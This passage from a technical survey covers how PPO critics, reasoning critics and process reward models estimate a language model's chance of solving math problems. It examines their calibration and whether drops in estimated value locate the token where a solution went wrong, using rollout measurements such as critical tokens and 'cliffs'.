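The identity also holds for whole steps, as the divisor problem shows. Before step 3 the value is 0.55, so the odds of success are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. The model skips the check in 5.5% of the continuations that succeed and 37.8% of those that fail, a ratio of 0.144. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.176, which is a value of 0.15, as in the table.

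Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity in *OPPO* and add an approximation for small changes: V′ − V ≈ V(1 − V) × log(p₁/p₀). The same evidence moves the value most when the outcome is most uncertain. A token that is half as common in successful continuations as in failed ones lowers a value of 0.50 to 0.33, but a value of 0.05 only to 0.026. A serious mistake in a solution that is already likely to fail therefore lowers the value only slightly, even if the values are perfect.

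*OPPO* estimates the ratio without a critic, by comparing how probable each token is with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Training then uses the size of each token's estimated change but takes its sign from the final grade. When training used the tokens' own estimated signs instead, accuracy on competition problems from AIME 2024 fell from 49.5% to 43.0%, below the 46.4% from giving every token in a response the same credit. This suggests that the signs of these estimates were also unreliable.

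The critic in *TPPO* outputs one number for each token, keeps a running total, and converts the total into a probability. Any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1 fits this form, so the form adds no information about which tokens matter and only changes what is easy for the network to learn. The training signal is still the final grade, and Wang and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees the learned numbers will match the true ratios.

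Training both kinds of critic on the same fixed model isolates the effect of the redesign. The standard critic matched the measured direction 50.51% of the time. The redesigned critic reached 52.71% overall and 53.94% on the clearer intervals (95% confidence interval 52.59% to 55.33%). The improvement is probably real but tiny. Noise in the measured directions can't be lowering the score much, because even if a quarter of them were wrong, the redesigned critic's true overall accuracy would be only about 55%.

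Math scores rose much more. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 34.6% with ordinary PPO to 41.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for one with 8 billion.

A critic can improve training without locating errors. At λ = 1, the setting in these runs, the estimate that PPO subtracts from the grade depends only on the text before the token, so it shifts the credit for every possible next token by the same amount. *Le Critique* explains that an inaccurate estimate therefore leaves the average update correct and can only make it noisier. A critic that has learned little more than how hard each problem is can reduce that noise, so better benchmark scores are not evidence that the critic's estimates drop where the output went wrong.

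Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of each token's credit agreed with a rollout-based reference 15 to 20 points more often than under ordinary PPO, at every stage after the first. This too is weak evidence that the redesigned critic can locate errors. Its estimates always lie between 0 and 1, so the grade minus the estimate is positive at every token of a right answer and negative at every token of a wrong one, whatever the critic has learned. An ordinary critic's estimates can stray outside that range and flip the sign, so some of the gain may come from keeping them inside it.

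### Critics that reason before they score

The best evidence that critics can do better comes from Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They argue that ordinary critics fail partly because they must produce a value in one pass through the network. Predicting whether a partial solution will succeed may require many sequential reasoning steps, and results in complexity theory suggest that a single pass of fixed depth cannot do some computations of this kind. Those results concern the worst case, so they do not show that a single pass cannot compute the values of math solutions. The experiments are consistent with the argument, since ordinary critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters had similar errors and the results varied sharply between random seeds.

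GenAC instead uses a language model critic that writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, and the size and recent success rate of the model that wrote the solution. The prompt also includes instructions to look for progress, errors and confusion. After a warm-up on reasoning written by GPT-5, training rewards the critic for scores close to the final grade. The critic scores a solution once per segment of about 120 tokens.

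Shan and colleagues tested whether each critic could pick the best of several possible next segments, using 32 rollouts per candidate as the reference.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic did better here than in the 2024 audit, perhaps because its training used a fixed model and the test compared longer pieces of text. The reasoning critic was clearly better still, though with eight candidates it chose the wrong one two times out of three. Some of those misses may be noise, since two similar candidates can easily end up in the wrong order when ranked by 32 rollouts.

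The reasoning critic's advantage over the ordinary critic was larger on unfamiliar material. Its mean squared error was 20% lower on problems like those in training and 49% lower on science questions. Despite its knowledge of mathematics, GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 when given the same prompt, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's higher error to its lack of knowledge about the model it was scoring.

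A mean squared error of 0.051 still means that a typical estimate is off by about 0.2, including noise in the reference. The critic also reasons separately at each point, so its errors at neighboring points may be less correlated than an ordinary critic's. If the errors have a standard deviation s of 0.2 and a correlation r of 0.5 between neighboring points, the error in the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.20, so only large drops in estimated value would be informative.

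Shan and colleagues give an example in which the problem asks where two curves have parallel tangents. The reasoning critic scores the correct opening at 0.6, then gives 0.1 after a step that dismisses a valid solution, and its written reasoning identifies the misconception. The ordinary critic's scores are uninformative. The written reasoning is an advantage because a person can check it. But this is a single chosen example, and the critic is instructed to look for errors. Its score might have dropped because it detected a mistake, even if the model would often have corrected it. Rollouts from before and after that step would show whether the mistake lowered the model's chance of solving the problem.

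The GenAC paper estimates that each round of training takes 2.1 times as much compute as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO, a popular method that has no critic. The model trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% on six math benchmarks, compared with 50.9% over three runs of a PPO baseline with a pretrained critic.

The critic's compute use matters less when explaining a single failure. A solution of 4,000 tokens has about 33 segments, and scoring them with about 300 tokens of reasoning each takes roughly 10,000 generated tokens. Running 128 rollouts from each of the same 33 points, averaging 2,000 tokens per rollout, would take more than 8 million. A developer could use the critic to pick out a few suspicious steps and run rollouts only from those, although this would miss any failure trigger where the critic's score did not change.

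## A calibrated critic that reacts after the error

A critic that misses changes within a response can still forecast the grade well once the response is finished. Wu and colleagues at ByteDance Seed found a clear example in a December 2025 study, revised in January 2026. They wanted a language model to decline a question, or flag the doubtful parts of its answer, when it was likely to be wrong. This requires a confidence score, and one they tried was the PPO critic's estimate at the last token. It was an ordinary critic that learned from final grades while PPO trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math problems.

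### Measuring calibration

The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups scores into bins and compares the average score in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Suppose a critic scores 100 answers at 0.9, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 0.3, of which 35 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error is their average, 0.075, because the bins are the same size.

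With bins, a tiny change in a score can push it over a boundary and abruptly change the measured error. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replaced the bins with a weighted average, and Wu and colleagues used this version. It takes the difference between outcome and score for every answer, averages these differences over answers with similar scores, and then averages the absolute values of the results. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the user doesn't have to choose the width of the range that counts as similar, because the procedure searches for the width that equals the resulting calibration error.

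A low calibration error doesn't make a forecast informative. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that a predictor can score perfectly on the binned measures by returning the average success rate for every input. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly criticizes the diagrams that accompany the smoothed measure for leaving out sharpness, which is roughly how far the forecasts differ from the average.

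Two other measures fill this gap. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so it penalizes vague forecasts as well as biased ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### The value at the last token

The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The table shows five of the fifteen confidence scores that Wu and colleagues compared.

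| Confidence score | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO critic, last token | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.881 | 38.7% |
| Small model's stated confidence, trained with a Brier reward | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.902 | 39.5% |
| GPT-5's stated confidence | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.706 | 68.0% |
| o4-mini's stated confidence | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.738 | 52.7% |
| Small model's stated confidence after ordinary PPO | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.786 | 36.1% |

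The critic had the lowest calibration error and the lowest Brier score of all fifteen. The comparison with GPT-5 somewhat favors the critic, because GPT-5 was only prompted for its confidence, while the critic had trained on many attempts at similar problems by the model it was scoring. The test sets are also small. On the 2024 AIME contest, the critic's calibration error was 0.070, higher than the 0.032 for trained stated confidence. On the 2025 contest, the critic did better, at 0.042 compared with 0.077.

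Even this critic's estimates were far from the true values. At the last token the answer is complete, so the true value is either 1 or 0, and the critic's Brier score of 0.141 is also its mean squared error as a value estimate. Its typical error was therefore about 0.38, the square root of 0.141. A constant forecast of 0.387 would have had a Brier score of 0.237, so the critic removed about 40% of the uncertainty, even with the complete solution as input.

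Its calibration also didn't carry over to other kinds of questions. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the small model answered 3.1% of questions correctly and the critic's calibration error was 0.665. If the critic was too optimistic throughout, its average score must have been about 0.70. Yet its AUC was 0.734, higher than the 0.664 for Grok-4's stated confidence, so its scores still carried some information about which answers were right.

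*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a milder version of the same problem. Its judge, a model that estimates the probability that an answer is right, separated right answers from wrong ones well on hard problems (AUC 0.89), but its average estimate was 28% when only 17% were right. The correction applied to its scores had been fitted on answers of mixed difficulty. The proposed fix is to fit a new correction on about a hundred labeled hard answers. Calibration holds for a particular mix of problems, so it has to be checked again when the mix changes.

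The meaning of the critic's value also depends on the reward. In *From Critic to Confidence* (2026), a model predicts numbers and the reward shrinks as the prediction gets further from the truth. The critic's value therefore estimates how close the prediction will be, rather than the chance that it is exactly right.

### Where the value fell

Since the critic outputs a value at every token, Wu and colleagues also considered using it as a running confidence score within the solution. They report that the value fell when the text reached a contradiction, when the model resorted to guessing or trying cases one by one, and when the model had made little progress as its token budget ran down. The value didn't fall at the earlier error that led to the contradiction. It also rose late, when the model verified a conclusion rather than at the steps that had established it.

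This part of the study offers little evidence. The authors describe the experiments as preliminary and show two samples, both on problems from AIME 2024. They don't report how often the value fell late, or how many steps late it was.

They attribute the delay to the critic's target, which is the final outcome and not the correctness of the current step. This explains why the critic might ignore a harmless mistake, but not why it would ignore a harmful one, because a good forecast of the final outcome should fall as soon as the chance of success does. Either the critic missed the mistake, or its forecast was right not to fall because the model would usually have caught the mistake in time, as in the divisor problem.

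The falls in predicted value caused by a shrinking token budget raise a separate difficulty. A model that has used most of its budget without progress is less likely to finish, so the true value falls too. But the loss accumulates over thousands of tokens, none of which needs to be wrong, so there is no single place where such a solution failed.

An earlier case comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 the professional player Lee Sedol lost a five-game match to DeepMind's program AlphaGo but won the fourth game. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, recounts that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of that game. Commentators praised Lee's move 78 and identified AlphaGo's reply, move 79, as a mistake. AlphaGo's value network estimated the program's chance of winning from a position, and this estimate fell eight moves after the mistake. NPR's *After three losses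 master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the network's output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87".

Garlock (2016) reported the next day, in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, that Redmond, a professional player and commentator, had revised his first impression of the turning point. After going over the game again, he concluded that Lee's celebrated move 78 didn't work. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo could still have held its position after move 78, and move 79 was responsible for most of the loss. A value of 70% may have been reasonable just before move 79 but far too high for the next eight moves.

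A natural explanation for the delay in Go is that judging move 79 when it was played required foreseeing a long sequence of replies, and each later move left less to foresee. Text is probably similar. Detecting a false step in algebra may require redoing the algebra, but once the solution contains two incompatible results, the critic only has to detect the conflict.

### Stated confidence for each claim

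Wu and colleagues stopped using the critic for this purpose and had the model state its confidence in each part of its answer. The model reasons privately, then writes its final solution as a series of claims, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a short note on any source of doubt.

They had no labels for individual claims, so training had to combine the claims' confidences into one for the whole response and reward the model for matching the final grade. One version multiplied the confidences. This works if errors in different claims are independent and the answer is right only when every claim is. But a wrong solution often contains several errors, and multiplication then lets the model be overconfident in each claim. Ten claims at 80% give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which may be a sensible confidence for a bad solution even though 80% is far too high for most of its claims. The other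 version took the minimum. The model can then reach 11% only by giving at least one claim 11%, which encourages it to single out the weakest claim.

GPT-5 then judged every claim on BeyondAIME, with access to the correct final answer.

| Model | AUC for claims | Calibration error | Claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, minimum | 0.788 | 0.258 | 53.7% |
| Small model, product | 0.741 | 0.311 | 49.7% |
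| Small model before training | 0.617 | 0.456 | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.719 | 0.130 | 89.1% |

Gemini's low calibration error mostly reflects its accuracy. When 89% of its claims are right, a model that is highly confident in all of them is nearly calibrated. The minimum did better than the product on individual claims, as expected from the argument above, but the product was better calibrated for whole responses (0.166 against 0.220).

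Most of the AUC of 0.788 for claims could come from telling good solutions from bad ones, rather than from finding the bad claims within a solution. The AUC pools claims from all solutions, and wrong claims are concentrated in solutions that fail. Suppose the model trained with the minimum gave every claim in a solution the same confidence. Its AUC for whole responses was 0.863, and 38.4% of its answers were right. If the solutions with right answers contained only right claims, and all solutions had equally many claims, about 72% of right claims came from successful solutions. The AUC for claims would then be roughly 0.72 × 0.863 + 0.28 × 0.5, or 0.76, which is close to the reported 0.788 even though the model could not tell claims apart within a solution. Comparing right and wrong claims only within the same solution would be a better test of whether it can locate errors.

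The study didn't score the critic on claims, so it is unclear how much the switch to stated confidence helped. It also didn't score the private reasoning, because a step there can be correct even when confidence in the solution should be low. For example, a step that correctly spots an earlier mistake may be a sign that the solution is in trouble. The claim scores therefore apply only to the model's write-up, and the failure may have begun thousands of tokens earlier.

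### A calibrated critic can be three steps late

Even a perfectly calibrated critic can show the delay that Wu and colleagues saw. Suppose 50 of 100 solutions contain a fatal error at step 3, meaning that no continuation from there succeeds, while the other 50 have no errors and reach the correct answer. A critic scores every solution at 0.5 through step 5. The consequences of the error become visible at step 6, and from then on the critic scores the 50 flawed solutions at 0 and the others at 1.

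This critic is perfectly calibrated at every step. Through step 5, it gives 0.5 to all 100 solutions, and exactly half of them succeed. From step 6 on, every solution it scores 0 fails and every solution it scores 1 succeeds. But on each failed solution, the true value falls from 0.5 to 0 at step 3, while the critic's estimate doesn't make the same drop until step 6. A reader who used that drop to locate the error would pick step 6, which did not lower the true value.

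The example is one case of a general result. Let I be whatever information the critic uses from the text, which may be only a small part of it, and let R be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the critic outputs v = E[R | I], the share of outputs with that information that end right. Then among all the outputs with the same score,

E[R | v] = E[ E[R | I] | v ] = E[v | v] = v

The first equality is the law of total expectation, which applies because v depends only on I. Each group of outputs that the critic can't distinguish succeeds at rate v, and merging groups with the same rate doesn't change the rate. So any forecast that correctly uses part of the information is calibrated, however small that part is.

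A calibrated critic's score could depend only on the problem, in which case it would never change during an attempt. It could depend on the length of the text so far, and would then drift down on long attempts. It could also depend on whether the text has acknowledged a contradiction. A critic that had learned only this last signal would be calibrated, and its score would fall exactly where the ByteDance critic's did. Wu and colleagues compare the critic to a "semantic classifier", one that responds to the kind of passage it is given.

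They also give an example of a related limit. A model makes two guesses at one question, one of them right, and gives each a confidence of 1/2. It makes three guesses at another question, one of them right, and gives each a confidence of 1/3. These confidences are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among the guesses at either question, because they differ only between questions. Finding the bad step in a single answer requires even finer discrimination.

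The Brier score can expose a late critic if someone has also measured the true values. Writing V for the true value of a partial output, and averaging over outputs at the same step,

mean (v − R)² = mean (v − V)² + mean V(1 − V)

The last term is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the text. In the example, it is 0 from step 3 onward because each solution's outcome is determined by then, but the late critic's Brier score stays at 0.25 until step 6. The difference between the two is the error caused by the delay. Without rollouts, we couldn't tell whether a Brier score of 0.25 at step 4 came from this delay or from justified uncertainty about an undecided solution.

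### Process reward models as forecasts

Users often read a PRM's score as the probability that a solution will succeed. To test this, Park and colleagues ran rollouts from six models' partial solutions and compared the success rates with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used PRM. The scores were too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. A PRM's only input is the text, so it can't lower its score when a weaker model will write the rest.

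Overestimates matter when a system uses the scores to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed to get at least one success with probability C is log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), rounded up. For C = 0.99, that is one attempt when p is 0.99 and 21 when p is 0.20. With uncorrected scores, Llama-3.2-1B made about one attempt per problem on MATH500 under this rule and solved 22.8%. With corrected scores, it used 64% of a budget of 64 attempts and solved 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it solved using the full budget.

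The correction replaces the PRM's final layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Training uses a different lopsided penalty for each quantile. For the 10th percentile, it penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes the prediction down until only about a tenth of the true values lie below it. Park and colleagues fitted this layer on rollouts from 500 problems. They used the predicted 10th percentile, a deliberately cautious estimate, to choose the number of attempts. The calibration errors below are for the predicted median.

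| Model writing the solutions | Test | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH500 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.508 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.236 | 0.004 |

The most impressive result, in the last row, is also the least informative. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these contest problems, so a score near zero at every step of every solution is almost perfectly calibrated. In such cases, much of the gain can come from learning that a particular model usually fails at a particular kind of problem, which doesn't help find a bad step.

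Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, fit the whole distribution of success probabilities using optimal transport, which guarantees that the quantiles stay in order. On average, their method reduced calibration error by 70% on MATH500 and 52% on the AIME problems. The absolute errors are much less encouraging. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the method lowered the error from 0.770 to 0.423, and their own version of the quantile method reached 0.433, far above the 0.069 that Park and colleagues report for the same model and PRM. The benefit therefore seems to depend heavily on how one fits and measures the correction. Ma and colleagues caution that their method is limited by the PRM's ability to rank solutions, and can't recover useful estimates when that ability is poor.

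In October 2026, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separated two sources of error. If π₁ is the model whose rollouts supplied the PRM's training labels and π₂ is the model now writing, the error in the PRM's score r is

r − V(π₂) = [r − V(π₁)] + [V(π₁) − V(π₂)]

The first bracket is ordinary prediction error. The second is the gap between two models' chances of finishing the same text, and it would remain even if the PRM had learned its training labels perfectly. When π₁ is the stronger model, the second bracket is positive and the PRM overestimates.

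BayesianPRM attaches several scoring heads to one network and averages their scores with weights that vary with the text. A small second network, trained on held-out rollout counts, gives more weight to heads that are likely to be reliable on that text. The system also shifts weight toward heads that give lower scores, to counter overestimation. On four tests of reasoning about images, its average calibration error was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard PRM, and its Brier score was 0.173, compared with 0.209.

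### Whether recalibration can move the largest drop

The simplest corrections pass every score through the same increasing function. Park and colleagues note that this leaves the ranking of partial solutions unchanged, so a search would keep the same candidates. But it changes the sizes of the drops in score, so the largest drop can move to a different step.

Suppose a PRM is too optimistic and the right correction is to divide its predicted odds of success by ten. This correction is an increasing function of the score, and Platt scaling, a standard two-parameter method, can fit it. A score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1, which become 4.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.83.

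| | Raw score | Drop | Corrected score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4 | 0.98 | | 0.83 | |
| After step 4 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| After step 5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The largest drop is at step 5 in the raw scores but at step 4 in the corrected scores. Optimistic scores bunch near 1, which hides the size of early losses. Anyone who reads a drop as a decrease in the chance of success should therefore first correct the scores using problems and models like the ones under study.

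This kind of correction applies a strictly increasing function to the score, so it can't change whether the score rises, falls or stays the same at a step. The late critic's estimate doesn't move at step 3, and no such correction could make it fall there. For the same reason, correction couldn't improve the near-chance results that Wang and colleagues found when they tested the direction of change. It also doesn't help methods that mark the first step whose score falls below a cutoff, provided the cutoff is adjusted by the same function, because they would still mark the same step.

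The quantile and optimal-transport methods also use the PRM's internal representation of the text, so they can give different corrected scores to two partial solutions with the same raw score. This can create a drop where the raw scores had none. If the representation contains traces of an error that the raw score didn't reflect, the correction could move the drop to the step where the error occurred. But Park and colleagues credit their method's success partly to information such as the category of the question and the position of the step. If a correction has learned that late steps tend to have lower success rates, it can create a drop between two correct steps.

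BayesianPRM can also create misleading drops because it shifts weight toward the lower-scoring heads. For a small shift, this lowers the average score by roughly the variance of the heads' scores multiplied by the strength of the shift. If the heads give similar scores on one step and their scores diverge on the next, the combined score falls even when their average before the shift hasn't changed. An unusual but valid argument could produce that pattern, and the largest drop would then mark the step that was hardest to score.

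## Success probability measured token by token

All the scores so far came from trained networks, so a drop in the wrong place may have been caused by a flaw in the network. Running rollouts at every token removes that possibility. The measurements are noisy but unbiased, and they can show whether the model's real chance of success drops most at the error.

### Critical tokens and pivotal tokens

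Two groups measured success probability token by token in late 2024. Lin, Liang and colleagues (*Critical Tokens Matter*, 2024) took 100 failed solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems, all written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and ran 64 rollouts after each token. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no rollout succeeded, provided the success rate stayed below 5% from then on. All but one of the 200 solutions had such a token. In their main example, the critical token is "owed", and the model does much better if it writes "paid" instead.

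The critical token differed from the token that people had marked as the error in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. On GSM8K, the critical token came before the marked error 33 times and after it 32 times. On MATH, it came before the error 56 times and after it 31 times. A critical token can come after the error because the model could still have caught the mistake for a while. When the critical token came first, the solution already had almost no chance of success before the marked error. An exact match is a strict standard, though, since a difference of one token counts the same as a difference of a hundred.

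The definition also tends to pick out the end of a decline. If the true value falls to 3% before reaching zero, all 64 rollouts will fail about 14% of the time at that point, so chance largely determines which token first shows no successes. When Lin and colleagues prevented the model from writing the critical token, it succeeded about 30% of the time, but the success rate with the token kept was zero by definition, so the comparison had no independent baseline.

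Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for "pivotal tokens", which sharply raise or lower the success rate. The search compares the success rates at the two ends of a passage, splits the passage if they differ enough, and repeats this until it reaches single tokens. This takes far fewer rollouts than testing every token, but it can miss a drop that a later rise cancels out. One illustration uses 529 completions after each token of a GPT-4o solution, with a cutoff of 0.2. The standard error of a measured change is then at most about 0.03, so a change of 0.2 is almost certainly real.

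### A threshold for every token

The most thorough measurements come from Ko and colleagues, who tested seven Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution each for 100 problems from GSM1K (a newer set resembling GSM8K), 100 from MATH500 and all 30 from AIME 2025, for a total of 1,610 solutions. Ko and colleagues ran 64 rollouts after every token, stopping early if the success rate stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row.

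This took 4,047 GPU-hours, or about 2.5 hours per solution. The computation grows with the square of the solution's length, because doubling the length doubles the number of starting points and about doubles the text left to write from each. Without early stopping, a solution of 1,000 tokens requires about 32 million tokens of rollouts, and one of 10,000 tokens 3.2 billion.

Write p for the measured success rate just before a token and q for the rate just after it. The token is a cliff if

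p − q > 0.1 + 1.645 × SE, where SE = √(p(1 − p)/64 + q(1 − q)/64)

The 0.1 comes from *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which ignores smaller drops when judging whether a solution made steady progress. SE is the standard error of the measured drop, and 1.645 standard errors is the usual margin for a one-sided test at the 95% level.

Suppose 40 of 64 rollouts succeed before a token and 24 succeed after it. The success rate drops by 0.25, from 0.625 to 0.375. The standard error is 0.086 and the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.086 = 0.241, so the token is a cliff. With 39 successes before it, the drop would be 0.234 and the token would not be a cliff. The threshold is lower near 0 and 1, where the rates are less noisy. The smallest drop that can count is 12 successes out of 64, for example from 12 to none. A solution whose success rate never reaches 0.18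 therefore can't have a cliff. This ruled out more than half of the smallest Llama model's failed solutions.

Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs, spread over 358 of the 1,610 solutions.

### How many cliffs are noise

Every token tested is another chance for noise to produce a false cliff. If the true value is 0.5 both before and after a token, the measured drop has a standard error of 0.088 and will pass the threshold about 0.3% of the time. A solution whose value stays near 0.5 for a few hundred tokens will therefore have about one false cliff on average. False cliffs are much rarer when the value is close to 0 or 1.

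Ko and colleagues sort cliffs into three types, which also makes it possible to estimate how many are false. The types depend on whether the model wrote its most likely token, and on how uncertain it was about what to write. The percentages they report for each model imply these totals:

| Type | What the model wrote | Cliffs | Share of all tokens, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-off | A token other than its first choice | 272 | 3–5% |
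| Uncertain | Its first choice, with real competition | 224 | 20–32% |
| Deterministic | Its first choice, at over 99% probability | 207 | 64–78% |

The other six cliffs were tokens that the model wrote despite being almost certain of a different one.

A sampled-off cliff suggests a bad draw, and an uncertain cliff suggests an open choice that the model got wrong. At a deterministic cliff, the true drop should be close to zero, because a settled belief has already lowered the value before the model writes it down. Here the drop should be exactly zero, because the models' sampling settings keep only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 80% to 95% of the probability, so a token above 99% is the only one a rollout can write next. Rollouts from before and after the token therefore continue from the same text. Unless the software tokenized the cut text differently, all 207 deterministic cliffs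 are noise.

If the other tokens produce false cliffs at the same rate as deterministic ones, there are about 290 false cliffs in total, or 41% of all cliffs. This is a rough estimate because uncertain tokens may be more or less common where the value is near 0.5.

False cliffs would also explain some of the study's other results. Within the Qwen3 and Llama families, larger models had a higher proportion of deterministic cliffs, which Ko and colleagues interpret as a shift from sampling errors to deterministic ones. Larger models may instead have fewer real cliffs, so that false ones make up a larger share of the total. When the researchers trained models to avoid cliff tokens, training on deterministic cliffs helped least. They attribute this to near-certain choices being hard to change, but if the cliffs were false, the tokens did no harm and avoiding them would not help.

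When they compared success rates only at every fourth token, they found just 41% of the cliffs. They say this is because the value can recover between the points compared. But the value has little room to recover within four tokens, and a drop that disappears that quickly may not have been real. Some real drops close to the threshold would also fall short of it if measured again.

Raising the base from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves 202 cliffs, and a token that leaves the value at 0.5 would pass less than once in 10,000 times. Ko and colleagues rejected this setting because it missed many clear triggers. It would suit someone who would rather miss a trigger than blame a token wrongly.

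### Resampling before and after the cliff

Another way to remove false cliffs is to measure the drop again. For each solution with a cliff, Ko and colleagues drew 64 new rollouts from just before the first cliff and 64 from just after it. The table gives the average success rates for failed solutions, with the number of solutions in parentheses. The false-cliff estimates come from applying the calculation above to each model.

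| Model | Estimated false cliffs | GSM1K, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 0.43, 0.28 (4) | 0.45, 0.34 (9) |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 0.38, 0.36 (4) | 0.58, 0.43 (9) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58% | 0.67, 0.49 (8) | 0.48, 0.39 (14) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46% | 0.63, 0.38 (20) | 0.44, 0.31 (21) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 0.60, 0.23 (21) | 0.54, 0.27 (27) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.59, 0.32 (20) | 0.47, 0.15 (21) |
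| Llama-3.2-1B | 12% | 0.52, 0.20 (31) | 0.43, 0.23 (22) |

The drops are large for the Llama models. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the difference is 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.50). The models with the most estimated false cliffs generally have smaller drops. For Qwen3-4B on GSM1K the drop almost disappears, although that comparison uses only four solutions.

The average drop was about 0.23 in failed solutions and 0.11 in solutions that reached the right answer. Over all 358 it was 0.19, about the same as the smallest drop that counts as a cliff. The original measurements must therefore have been too large on average, as expected when noise affects which tokens are selected.

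Ko and colleagues also emphasize that for every failed solution, at least one of the 64 new rollouts from before the cliff succeeded. This is much weaker evidence. Under the rule, a token can be a cliff only if at least 12 of the original 64 rollouts from before it succeeded, so 64 more are nearly certain to include a success.

The comparison of success rates is still an intervention, and it shows that first cliffs often reduced these models' chances of success. It doesn't show that any particular cliff did, because the published rates are averages. To attribute a failure to one token in a solution, a developer would need to check the new rollouts for that token.

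### Real drops and false statements

Sometimes the success probability drops right at the error. In one failed solution, Llama-3.1-8B had to factor 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, and its chance of success fell sharply at the 7 that should have been a 3.

The success rate dropped sharply twice in the self-corrected solution described earlier, a Qwen3-4B attempt at an AIME problem, but neither drop occurred at the mistake, a number miscalculated as 443. The rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34, partly recovered, then fell from 0.44 to 0.16. It rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and started to correct its arithmetic.

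Such recoveries are common. Of the 358 solutions with a cliff, 32.4% still reached the right answer. For Qwen3-8B, the share was about half. The overall share is consistent with the new rollouts, in which the success rate just after the first cliff averaged about 0.37.

A token can also lower the chance of success without being false. *Phi-4 Technical Report* notes that pivotal tokens "often are not actual mistakes" and gives an algebra example. The model can clear the fractions in an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator. Both methods are valid, but this model is more reliable when it cross-multiplies. A drop in success probability at the first token of the other method would correctly identify a risky choice for this model, even though an annotator would be right to find no error there.

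The cause of an error and its remedy depend on the type of cliff. If a sampled-off cliff is real, the model had a better option and missed it by chance, so trying again may be enough. When Ko and colleagues replaced the sampled token with the model's first choice at 17 of Qwen3-8B's sampled-off cliffs, the success rate rose in 15 cases. At a real uncertain cliff, the model's first choice was worse than its alternatives. Always choosing the most likely token would repeat the error, so the better remedy is to change the model's preference. Ko and colleagues trained three models on these cliffs, and accuracy on grade-school and MATH500 problems rose for all three.

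Bachmann and colleagues prove that the value can only rise on average over successful solutions, but they found that it often falls within individual ones. On AIME 2024, 15% to 45% of correct solutions made steady progress by their measure, depending on the model. They often trace sharp drops to tangents, in which the model pursues an approach that looks promising but leads nowhere. Every statement in a tangent may be true, so there may be no first error to find.

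The success rate also rises sharply at some apparently trivial steps. In one solution, it jumps after a routine calculation that was difficult for the model for no obvious reason. The measurements show where the model's chances of success changed, but explaining why takes further work, such as rewording the step and measuring again. Many failures have no marked change to locate. In all 30 of Llama-3.2-1B's failed attempts at AIME 2025, the success rate stayed below 0.05 throughout.

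### Reading values from inside the model

Computing each token's value would take much less compute if the model's internal activations already reflected it. Researchers test this with probes, small predictors trained on those activations. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3-1.7B at one highly uncertain point in each of 500 solutions. They listed every next token with a probability of at least 1% and ran 128 rollouts from each.

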